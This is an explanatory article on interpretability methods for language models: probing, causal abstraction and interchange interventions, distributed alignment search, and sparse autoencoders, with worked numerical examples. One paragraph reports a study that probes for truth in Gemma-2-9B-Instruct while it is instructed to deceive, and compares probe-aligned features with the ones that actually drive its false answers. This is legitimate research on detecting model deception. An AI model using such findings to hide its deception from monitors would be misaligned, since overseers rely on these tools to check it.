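# Sparse autoencoders and differential binary masking: finding features and circuits in language models

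## Neurons, features and circuits in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its developers can print every weight and every intermediate number. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) notes that in this sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about the network, but people learn little from them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to restate the computation in terms a person can follow. Sparse autoencoders and differential binary masking are two of its techniques, and both require first choosing which quantities inside the model to treat as the units of an explanation.

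### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "The manager that the parents like" to study how one handles grammar. The next word should be "is", because the subject is "manager", although the nearer noun "parents" would take "are". The model's score is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". If the model gets the grammar right, its score is negative for this prompt and positive for "The managers that the parents like".

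The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (six here, if each word is one token). For each token, it looks up a list of d numbers called the embedding. BERT, an early and small transformer, has d = 768. The model then keeps one such list at each token position and updates it layer by layer. This running list is the residual stream, and its numbers at one layer and position form a hidden vector.

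Each layer makes two additions. With h for the hidden vectors that enter the layer, and leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each part only adds to the hidden vector, so the vector after any layer equals the embedding plus all contributions so far. Researchers can therefore remove or replace one part's contribution and leave the others alone.

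Attention moves information between positions. Several heads work in parallel, and each computes three shorter vectors from every hidden vector: a query, a key and a value. At "like", a head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position up to that point, scales the results, and uses the softmax function to turn them into weights that sum to 1. Suppose the scaled scores are 3 for "manager" and 0 for the other five tokens. Softmax exponentiates them, and e³ is about 20.1, so "manager" gets a weight of 20.1/25.1 = 0.80 and each other token gets 0.04. The head then averages the values with these weights and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the hidden vector at "like". If the value at "manager" depends on grammatical number, this moves the information that "manager" is singular four positions to the right. Real models can take a less direct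 route. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) found that in BERT, which predicts blanked-out words, number passes from a noun to its verb between the 3rd and 8th of twelve layers, mostly by way of other tokens.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to length d. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden vector at the final position into logits, one score per token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If "is" has a logit of 5 and "are" has a logit of 3, the probability of "is" is e² ≈ 7.4 times that of "are".

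### Why a single neuron is a poor unit

A neuron is one coordinate of a hidden vector as the model stores it. Neurons are the obvious first candidates for units of analysis, and *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes how researchers linked individual neurons to sentiment, syntax, bias or particular strings of tokens. Some neurons have a neat interpretation, such as the "switch" neuron listed in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), which takes positive values on present-tense verbs and negative values on past-tense ones.

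Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from the image classifier ResNet50: one neuron takes high values on lipstick and wild boars, and another responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. For Barez and colleagues, a polysemantic neuron must take large values for two distinct concepts, and changing those values must affect the model's behaviour for both. Which concepts count as distinct is partly subjective, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) concedes. A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons plausibly represents cutlery, and the paper calls it faceted, reserving "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to things like dice and poetry.

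A single concept can also be spread across many neurons. According to the 2021 survey, few neurons represent articles or the months of the year, whereas many represent open-ended categories such as nouns.

Part of the explanation is linear algebra. Suppose a hidden vector is (p, a), where p measures "plural" and a measures "animate". If we rotate it by 45 degrees to ((p − a)/√2, (p + a)/√2) and adjust the weights that take it as input to undo the rotation, every output of the model stays the same, but each coordinate now depends on both concepts. Nothing in the residual stream favours the first arrangement over the second, so Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say it has no privileged basis. The long middle list inside an MLP does have one, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately and a rotation would change the result. The case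 against neurons is therefore weaker there, since the nonlinearity encourages features to line up with neurons, though it doesn't guarantee it. Barez and colleagues cite recent work that finds this middle list more interpretable as it stands.

The usual remedy is to work with directions as well as coordinates. A feature is then any quantity that a researcher can both compute from a hidden vector and set. One example is a neuron's activation. Another is the dot product of the hidden vector with a direction, which a researcher can change by adding a multiple of that direction to the vector. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to such directions, so that a hidden vector is roughly a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known exceptions, such as concepts that lie along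 curved surfaces.

### More features than dimensions

If concepts are directions, a model can store more features than its hidden vector has dimensions, which is called superposition. At most d directions can be at right angles to one another in a d-dimensional space, so some of the features must overlap. A strong value on one feature then looks like a weak value on the features that overlap with it, an effect Elhage and colleagues call interference.

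In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate superposition with three colours in a plane. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2). The three arrows point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and any two have a dot product of −1/2. Each coordinate is a neuron. Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first rises with red and falls with green or blue, and the second rises with green and falls with blue.

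The sum of the three directions, each multiplied by its colour's amount, stores the amounts of red, green and blue. Taking the dot product of this sum with each direction and applying ReLU reads them back. For each colour, the dot product equals that colour's amount minus half the sum of the other two.

| Stored (red, green, blue) | Hidden vector | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
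| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.35) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single active colour is recovered exactly. Two equally strong colours are identified correctly but recovered at half strength. When all three are at full strength, the vector is zero. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a subtler example of a collision, in which dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) both map to (1/3, 0), so no method of reading the vector could tell them apart. If at most two colours are active at once, each vector comes from exactly one combination of colours.

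In the third row, only two colours are active, so the hidden vector determines the amounts, but the simple reader misses the green. A vector can therefore determine the values even when a given procedure cannot recover them. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) organises much of the theory around how wide a layer must be for each class of decoder.

More dimensions make the overlaps much smaller. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), known as the Welch–Rankin bound. With n = 3 and d = 2 this gives the 1/2 of the colour triangle, and with 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions it gives 0.03. Many small overlaps can still add up, so the number of features active at once has to stay low. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that when each feature is either on or off and the directions are well spread, a ReLU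 reader finds the active features with high probability as long as there are at most on the order of d/log n of them. For the evenly spaced sets they analyse, a guarantee that covers every possible combination of active features allows only about √d to be active at once.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Rarity helps because interference does the most harm when features occur together, and two independent features that are each present 10 percent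 of the time occur together only 1 percent of the time. The ReLU also helps by removing negative interference, and a small negative offset before it removes weak positive interference. Without the ReLU, the same network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

These were toy networks with invented data, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over to real ones. The idea that large language models store features in superposition is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't confirm it, because they can also arise without superposition. The rotation above produces them with two features in two dimensions, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which they arise even though there are enough neurons for every feature.

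### Contents, concepts and behaviours

Choosing "is" over "are" involves more than one hidden vector. One part of the model has to represent that "manager" is singular, another has to bring that information to the end of the prompt, and another has to raise the logit of "is". A circuit is a subset of the model's parts, and the connections between them, proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. The parts may be whole attention heads and MLP layers, or they may be features. Marks and colleagues argue for features because a circuit made of larger parts can be hard to use. For example, researchers may know that an MLP layer affects the choice between "is" and "are" without knowing what it contributes, because its neurons serve many unrelated purposes.

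Three questions about a language model are easy to confuse: which features a hidden vector contains, which of those features carry a given concept, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, and which connected parts of the model produce a given behaviour. Sparse autoencoders address the first question by learning a large set of features, only a few of which are active in any one hidden vector. Differential binary masking addresses the other two by learning which features, parts or connections to select. Causal abstraction defines a correct answer in terms of what the model does when researchers change its internal values.

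### Finding information and finding use

Probing is an older and simpler way to look for a concept. A researcher collects hidden vectors, labels each one (as singular or plural, for example), and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain the information, but the model may not use it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data filtered so that every sentence had a singular subject. The number of the subject therefore could not help with the task. Probes still recovered it from the recurrent encoders with about 79 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 percent, and did about as well on encoders trained on unfiltered data. The filter was imperfect, since its labels matched the reference labels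 for subject number only 88 percent of the time, but the main source of the information was the pretrained word vectors the encoders started from, which already reflected number. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy fell from 72–77 percent to 67–70 percent.

Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires changing something inside the model. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) remove the information that a probe has found and observe how the model's predictions change. If the probe's direction is w, they replace the activation h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. For example, h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1) give (1, −1), which has a dot product of zero with w. They repeat this with new probes until none can find the information. They found that how accurately a probe could detect a property in BERT did not correlate with how much the model's word predictions depended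 on that property.

Lasri and colleagues applied the same procedure to grammatical number in BERT. Probes could read number almost perfectly from nouns and verbs at every layer, even when a single probe handled both. The removal experiments showed that BERT does rely on number stored along linear directions, but that it uses separate directions for nouns and verbs, which the joint probe's success had not revealed.

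In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model answered "True" or "False" to factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden vector into features, then ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both changed 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 changed 27 percent. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random sets changed 1 percent. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the sensitivity ranking selects features for their estimated effect on the answer. When Tiwari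 and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2 percent against 8.5 percent.

Probes can also miss information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping in values from another image at the objects' positions changed the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those positions, but the same kind of swap no longer affected the prediction. A model cannot use information that its hidden vectors lack, as Lasri and colleagues say, but a failed probe shows only that one type of classifier did not find the information. The simple ReLU reader likewise missed the green in a vector that fully determined it.

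## When an algorithm counts as a description of a network

Replacing the values in part of a network with values from another input shows whether that part affects the output. To work out what the part computes, researchers need a hypothesis that predicts the result of each swap. For example, one algorithm for two-digit addition adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if necessary, and then adds the tens. Another counts up from the first number. Both give 42 for 17 + 25 and agree on every other sum, so researchers can't tell from a language model's answers alone which algorithm describes it better. The algorithms differ in their intermediate steps, since only the first has a carry.

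Causal abstraction is a way to test whether an algorithm describes a network. Geiger and colleagues write both as causal models, match parts of one to parts of the other, and check whether changing matched parts has matching effects. Researchers have also applied the theory to weather patterns, brains and epidemics, which are much harder to measure and change than a neural network.

### The algorithm as a causal model

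A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that gives the variable's value from the values of other variables. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a causal model of addition in which the carry is a variable. If the two numbers have the digits a₁₀a₁ and b₁₀b₁, its main rules amount to

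C = 1 if a₁ + b₁ ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise

output = 10 × (a₁₀ + b₁₀ + C) + the last digit of a₁ + b₁

For 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so C = 1 and the output is 10 × (1 + 2 + 1) + 2 = 42.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If H is the addition model, H[C ← 0] is the same model with the carry held at 0 whatever the digits are. On 17 + 25 it outputs 10 × (1 + 2 + 0) + 2 = 32. The last digit is still 2, because it doesn't depend on C.

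A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are its neurons, and each neuron's mechanism is the calculation that produces its value from earlier neurons. Setting a neuron to 0.3 during a run is a hard intervention.

### Matching parts of the network to variables

An alignment connects the two models. It sorts the network's neurons into cells that don't overlap, with one cell Π_X for each variable X of the algorithm and one cell for neurons that correspond to no variable. For each Π_X, the alignment also includes a map π_X from the values of its neurons to a value of X. For example, the cell for the carry might consist of two neurons in the hidden vector at the token "25", and its map would turn their values into a 0 or a 1.

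Applying all the maps at once translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. Call this translation τ. The maps translate interventions as well: setting the cell Π_X to the numbers z corresponds to setting X to π_X(z). With N for the network and b for an input, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if

τ(N[Π_X ← z](b)) = H[X ← π_X(z)](τ(b))

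for every input and every intervention that the alignment covers, including those that set several cells together. On the left, we intervene on the network and translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention first, and then run the algorithm. The equation compares every variable of the algorithm, so a correct final output is not enough.

### Swapping values between two runs

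To test the equation, researchers have to put numbers into the cell, and they don't know in advance which numbers mean "no carry". An interchange intervention takes them from a second run. The researcher runs a model M on a source input s, records the value X(s) that the variable X takes, and then runs M on a base input b with X held at that value:

M[X ← X(s)](b)

The source input also determines what the cell's values mean. The sum 30 + 47 has no carry, so whatever values the cell takes on "30+47=" count as C = 0. The researcher therefore only has to choose the cells, because the maps for inputs and outputs are already known and the map for each inner cell comes from labelling its values with the algorithm's value on the same input. If two inputs produce identical numbers in the cell but only one has a carry, this labelling is impossible and the abstraction fails for that choice of cells.

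Mueller and colleagues illustrate the procedure with 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. In the algorithm, the swap changes the carry from 1 to 0, so the output falls from 42 to 32. In the network, they record the values of the proposed carry features on "30+47=", insert them while the network processes "17+25=", and check whether it also outputs 32. Other outputs would suggest other explanations:

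| Network's output after the swap | What the features seem to carry |
|---|---|
| 42 | Nothing that changes this sum |
| 32 | The carry |
| 37 | The carry and the last digit |
| 77 | The whole answer |

A single pair can be misleading, so researchers repeat the test on many. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the outputs agree. For n pairs of a base b and a source s,

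IIA = (1/n) × the number of pairs for which N[Π_X ← Π_X(s)](b) and H[X ← X(s)](b) give the same output

If every base is its own source, the swaps change nothing and IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy at matching the algorithm. Mueller and colleagues leave out examples where the network gets the base or the source wrong without a swap, so that these mistakes don't count against the alignment.

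IIA depends heavily on which pairs of inputs are tested. Of the 100 combinations of two ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so two randomly chosen sums have the same carry with probability 0.45² + 0.55², or about 50 percent. In those cases, swapping the carry should not change the output. If the network always adds correctly, features with no effect would therefore get an IIA of about 50 percent. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling can leave out crucial cases, and they choose pairs for which swapping different variables should give different outputs.

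Removal experiments, such as those of Elazar and colleagues, fit the same framework but with a much simpler causal model. In Geiger and colleagues' version, the only inner variable records whether the researcher has removed the concept. If removing it worsens the network's behaviour in the predicted way, the concept matters. But the causal model has no variable for the concept's value, so the experiment doesn't show how the network uses the concept. The swap from carry 1 to carry 0 tests a more specific claim, because the causal model predicts which wrong answer the network should give.

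### A network built to match exactly

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to show what a perfect match looks like. Its task, hierarchical equality, takes four shapes as input, each a pentagon, square or triangle. The answer is True if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. So (pentagon, square, triangle, square) is True, and (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) is False. The obvious algorithm has two inner variables. Y₁ records whether the first pair matches, Y₂ records whether the second pair matches, and the output is True if Y₁ = Y₂.

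The network represents each shape by two arbitrary numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. If the first two shapes have the numbers (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), the first four hidden neurons compute

ReLU(a₁ − b₁), ReLU(a₂ − b₂), ReLU(b₁ − a₁), ReLU(b₂ − a₂)

For a pentagon and a square these are 0.824, 0, 0 and 0.757. Their sum is D₁, a measure of how far apart the two shapes are, and it is zero only if the shapes are the same. Four more neurons do the same for the second pair and give D₂. The remaining layers combine the two distances into

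score = |D₁ − D₂| − (1 − ε)(D₁ + D₂)

where ε is a small positive number. If only one pair matches, one distance is zero and the score is ε times the other, which is positive. If both pairs match, the score is zero, and if neither does, it is negative. A positive score therefore has to mean False. (The output rule printed in the paper treats a positive score as True, which would reverse every answer.)

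In the alignment, the cell for Y₁ is the first four hidden neurons and the cell for Y₂ is the other four. The table shows one base and one source with ε = 0.01, and what happens when one variable at a time takes its value from the source.

| Run | D₁ | D₂ | Score | Network | Y₁, Y₂ | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | 0 | 1.617 | 0.016 | False | True, False | False |
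| Source: square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | 1.581 | 0 | 0.016 | False | False, True | False |
| Base with Y₂ from the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | True | True, True | True |
| Base with Y₁ from the source | 1.581 | 1.617 | −3.13 | True | False, False | True |

The answer is False for both the base and the source, but each swap makes it True in both the network and the algorithm. The 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs give 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, or 531,441 combinations if Y₁ and Y₂ come from different sources. Geiger and colleagues supply code that verifies the match across these interventions, so the abstraction holds exactly here.

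Three operations turn this network into the algorithm. The first drops variables. We remove the second hidden layer, which corresponds to nothing in the algorithm, and compute the output directly from the first hidden layer. The second operation merges variables, so that each pair of input neurons becomes one shape, each group of four hidden neurons becomes Y₁ or Y₂, and the two output neurons become the answer.

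At this point, the values of Y₁ are still lists of four numbers. The possible inputs produce seven such lists: a list of four zeros when the shapes match, and a different list for each of the six ordered pairs of different shapes. The last operation merges these values, turning the list of zeros into True and the other six lists into False. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment breaks down into these three operations, in this order.

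Merging values discards information, in this case which two shapes differed. The loss is harmless here because the answer is the same for all six lists. Geiger and colleagues compare this with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, about a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it suggests that the bird would have ignored scarlet. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" describes the cause better than one that lists every shade.

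### Directions instead of neurons

The hand-built network is unusually tidy, because each variable has its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a smaller example in which this fails. Their network computes "p and q", where each of p and q is 0 for False or 1 for True. It has two hidden neurons,

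h₁ = p cos 20° − q sin 20°

h₂ = p sin 20° + q cos 20°

and it outputs True if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when p and q are both 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

The algorithm has two inner variables, V₁ = p and V₂ = q. The abstraction fails under the natural alignment of V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, taking V₁ from the source makes both variables True, so the algorithm outputs True. The same swap in the network combines h₁ = 0.60 from the source with h₂ = 0.94 from the base. These add up to 1.54, so the network outputs False.

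Of the 16 pairs of a base and a source, this is the only one for which swapping h₁ gives the wrong output. The IIA for V₁ is therefore 15/16, or 94 percent, even though neither neuron corresponds to a single variable. This score is less impressive than it looks, because "and" is usually False and even a feature with no effect would score 75 percent.

The network does store p and q separately, but along directions tilted 20 degrees from the neuron axes. Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates y₁ and y₂, which equal p and q exactly. In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), and undoing the rotation gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network now outputs True. With y₁ and y₂ in place of the neurons, all 16 pairs match for both variables.

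The rotation is an example of a bijective translation, a one-to-one map into a new set of coordinates. Because it has an inverse, it loses no information, and the translated network performs the same computation as the original. A distributed interchange intervention uses such a translation F in three steps. The researcher translates the hidden vectors of the base and the source, replaces the chosen features of the base with those of the source, and translates the result back:

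h_new = F⁻¹(F(h_base), with the chosen features taken from F(h_source))

If the chosen features are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, and R is the matrix with these directions as its rows, this becomes

h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

The formula replaces the base vector's component along the chosen directions with the source vector's component. In the example, R is the single direction (0.94, 0.34). Its dot product is 0 with the base vector and 1 with the source vector, so the intervention adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base vector. This changes both neurons, which explains why swapping only one of them was not enough.

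Geiger and Wu's group knew the correct rotation angle because they had built the network. For trained networks, they introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation. They trained a network on a version of hierarchical equality and found directions for Y₁ and Y₂ with an IIA of 100 percent. Looking at the weights would have given no sign that the network followed this algorithm.

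They also tested whether the directions for Y₁ only stored the two objects, which later layers then compared. That wasn't the case in this network, since they could not break the directions down into separate representations of the objects. A second experiment used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, where the sentences differed in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". Here too they found a perfect alignment, with a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But the directions for that variable did break down into representations of the two words, so the more detailed causal model was the better description.

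### Features that can be set one at a time

A feature is only useful for such tests if researchers can set it without changing the others. Setting the carry, for instance, should not change the last digit. Geiger and colleagues make this requirement precise with an intervention algebra, a collection of operations that each set a feature to a value and that follow two rules. Setting two different features has the same result in either order, and setting the same feature twice has the same result as making only the second setting. Operations that follow these rules behave exactly like hard interventions on separate variables, even if the model was not built from those variables.

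The digits of a number are a simple example. Starting from 25, setting the tens digit to 4 and the ones digit to 7 gives 47 in either order. Setting the tens digit to 4 and then to 9 gives 95, the same as setting it directly to 9. The digits are separate features even if a computer stores the number as a single variable. An operation that flips True to False and False to True breaks the second rule, because doing it twice restores the original value instead of giving the same result as doing it once.

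Modular features are features that follow these rules and that a bijective translation makes available. Neurons, directions at right angles to one another and whole attention heads all qualify. The three colours in a plane show why overlapping directions don't. Suppose the hidden vector is (0, 0), and we want its dot product with red to be 1 and with green to be 0. If we set red first, by adding the red direction (1, 0), the dot product with green drops to −0.5. Adding half of the green direction brings green back to 0 but lowers red to 0.75. If we set green first, nothing needs to change, and setting red then gives 1 for red and −0.5 for green. The result depends on the order, so the three dot products are not modular features. Any method that finds more features than the hidden vector has dimensions has the same problem.

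If the linear representation hypothesis is right, rotations are the only translations researchers need. Geiger and colleagues don't assume it is, so they also allow nonlinear translations. They cite small recurrent networks with "onion" representations, whose features no rotation can separate. They treat any choice of features as a hypothesis that interventions can refute.

### Degrees of faithfulness

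Exact abstraction is all or nothing. One mismatch among 16 pairs refutes it, and so would one among half a million. No one should expect a large language model to pass such a test, so researchers measure how closely an algorithm approximates the network. In the framework of Geiger and colleagues, any such measure of approximate abstraction requires three choices:

- a similarity measure, which compares the translated state of the network with the state of the algorithm after one intervention
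- a distribution over interventions, which determines how often each one occurs in the test
- a summary statistic, which turns the individual comparisons into a single number

An example adapted from theirs shows how much these choices matter. Suppose one model adds whole numbers correctly and a simpler one can add only multiples of ten, so we round each number down to a multiple of ten before comparing the models. For 17 + 25, the simpler model adds 10 and 20 to get 30, but the correct sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The simpler model is off by 10 whenever the ones digits add up to ten or more, and right otherwise.

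If all ones digits are equally likely, the simpler model is right 55 percent of the time. Its average error is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, the figure Geiger and colleagues give, and its largest error is 10. If the test only includes numbers with ones digits from 0 to 4, the ones digits never produce a carry and the simpler model is always right. How well the two models match therefore depends on the error measure and the test inputs.

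IIA is one combination of these choices. Its similarity measure is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't, its distribution covers the interchange interventions in the test set, and its statistic is the average. It is more lenient than exact abstraction because it allows some mismatches and compares only outputs. Other studies compare probabilities or logits. On one of their tasks, Mueller and colleagues average the squared difference between the logit that the causal model predicts and the network's actual logit. Geiger and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on the purpose, since safety may require a perfect description for some kinds of input but not others.

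A high score also means little if the causal model makes a weak claim. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model, to add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10. They tested several causal models, each with one inner variable P, against 256 directions learned at each layer.

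The model with P = X + Y + Z had an IIA of 100 percent at every layer. This only shows that those directions carry enough information to determine the answer. The more specific models were more informative. Up to layer 4, X, Y and Z could be located separately, which suggests that the network had not started adding. By layer 11, only the total remained. Between those layers, the models with partial sums were all only partly accurate, though the one with X + Y was more accurate than the other two. The proposed explanation is that GPT-2 can use X, but not Z, when it processes Y.

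Pîslar and colleagues address this by describing different inputs with different causal models, some of which have no inner variable. A model with no inner variable is trivially faithful, because it makes no claim about what happens between input and output. They therefore report both the IIA and the share of inputs whose model has an inner variable. They found that increasing that share lowered the IIA.

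## How a sparse autoencoder builds a set of features

In distributed alignment search, researchers first hypothesize that the model uses a variable, such as the carry, and then learn directions for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts. It is a small network, trained only on hidden vectors, that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions out of thousands or millions. Researchers work out afterwards what each direction stands for.

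The technique is older than today's language models. *Position* (2025) cites work from 2011 and 2014 in which SAEs learned features such as edges from images. Most later work on language models builds on two papers. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer.

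### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder computes one number for each latent from the hidden vector h, and the decoder uses these numbers to build an approximation ĥ of the vector. In the version of Bricken and colleagues,

f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_M v_M

M is the number of latents, f₁ to f_M are their activations, and v₁ to v_M are directions of length 1. To compute a latent's activation, the encoder subtracts a fixed vector b_dec from h, takes the dot product of the result with the latent's row of W_enc, adds an offset and applies ReLU. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely had 4,096 latents for an MLP with 512 neurons.

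The simple reader in the colour example was an encoder of this kind without offsets, but there we already knew the directions for red, green and blue. An SAE has to learn its directions from the hidden vectors alone, which is possible only if few features are active at once.

The loss has two terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a weight λ. Researchers use this penalty as a substitute for limiting the number of active latents, known as L0, because that count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient for training.

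Two SAEs with different latents can both rebuild the hidden vector (3, 3) exactly. One has latents along the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and uses an activation of 3 on each. The other has a latent along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), and uses only that one, with an activation of 4.24. The L1 penalty is 6 for the axes and 4.24 for the diagonal, so if vectors like (3, 3) are common, training will tend to produce a diagonal latent. If the two coordinates vary independently, the axis latents are useful because the diagonal can't rebuild vectors such as (3, 1) by itself. The learned latents depend on which values occur together in the data, so a diagonal latent can appear even if the model processes the two coordinates separately.

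### One training step

Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and collect its hidden vectors. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion. The language model's weights stay fixed. In each training step, the researchers draw a batch of vectors, encode and decode each one, and average the losses. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with each weight and offset of the SAE, and the optimiser adjusts each one slightly to lower the loss. Finally, the researchers rescale the decoder directions to length 1. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction.

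Suppose the hidden vector is 3v, so a single feature v is present with a true size of 3. The SAE already has the right direction, its activation f is currently 2, and λ = 1. The squared error is (3 − 2)² = 1 and the penalty is 2, for a loss of 3. The derivative of the loss with respect to f is

−2(3 − f) + λ = −2 + 1 = −1

so the loss falls as f rises. If we update only the encoder's offset, with a step size of 0.1, f increases to 2.1 and the loss drops to 0.81 + 2.1 = 2.91.

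Further steps raise f until the derivative is zero, at f = 3 − λ/2 = 2.5. The loss there is 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75, which is lower than the loss of 3 at the correct value, f = 3. Training therefore settles on a value that is too small, even though the SAE could represent the correct one perfectly. This effect, called shrinkage, reduces every active feature by λ/2 in this simple setting, and a feature whose true size is below λ/2 becomes zero.

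The encoder is deliberately simple. Finding the exact sparse combination behind a vector is computationally very hard in general. Bricken and colleagues tried several more sophisticated methods of approximating it, but preferred the SAE because it scales to billions of vectors and because they worried that a stronger method could recover features that the language model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so they expect it to be about as good at recovering features as the model is. This similarity doesn't show that the model uses any particular latent.

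### Separating whether from how much

Shrinkage arises because the encoder uses one number to represent both whether a feature is present and how strong it is. The L1 penalty is useful for determining whether the feature is present, but it distorts the estimate of its strength. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) separates the two tasks. A gated SAE computes a yes-or-no gate and a strength for each latent, then multiplies them. The L1 penalty applies only to the values that control the gate.

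In models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs removed the shrinkage and typically needed half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. Correcting the activation strengths explains only a small part of this gain. Rescaling and shifting an ordinary SAE's activations after training also removed the shrinkage, but it improved the reconstruction only slightly, so the L1 penalty evidently leads to worse directions as well. It is less certain whether people find gated latents easier to understand. Raters who didn't know which design each latent came from judged 342 latents and scored the gated ones 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

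Top-k SAEs drop the sparsity penalty and are trained only to minimise the squared error. The encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, an idea from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Dropping the penalty removes the cause of shrinkage, and researchers can set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used this design in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

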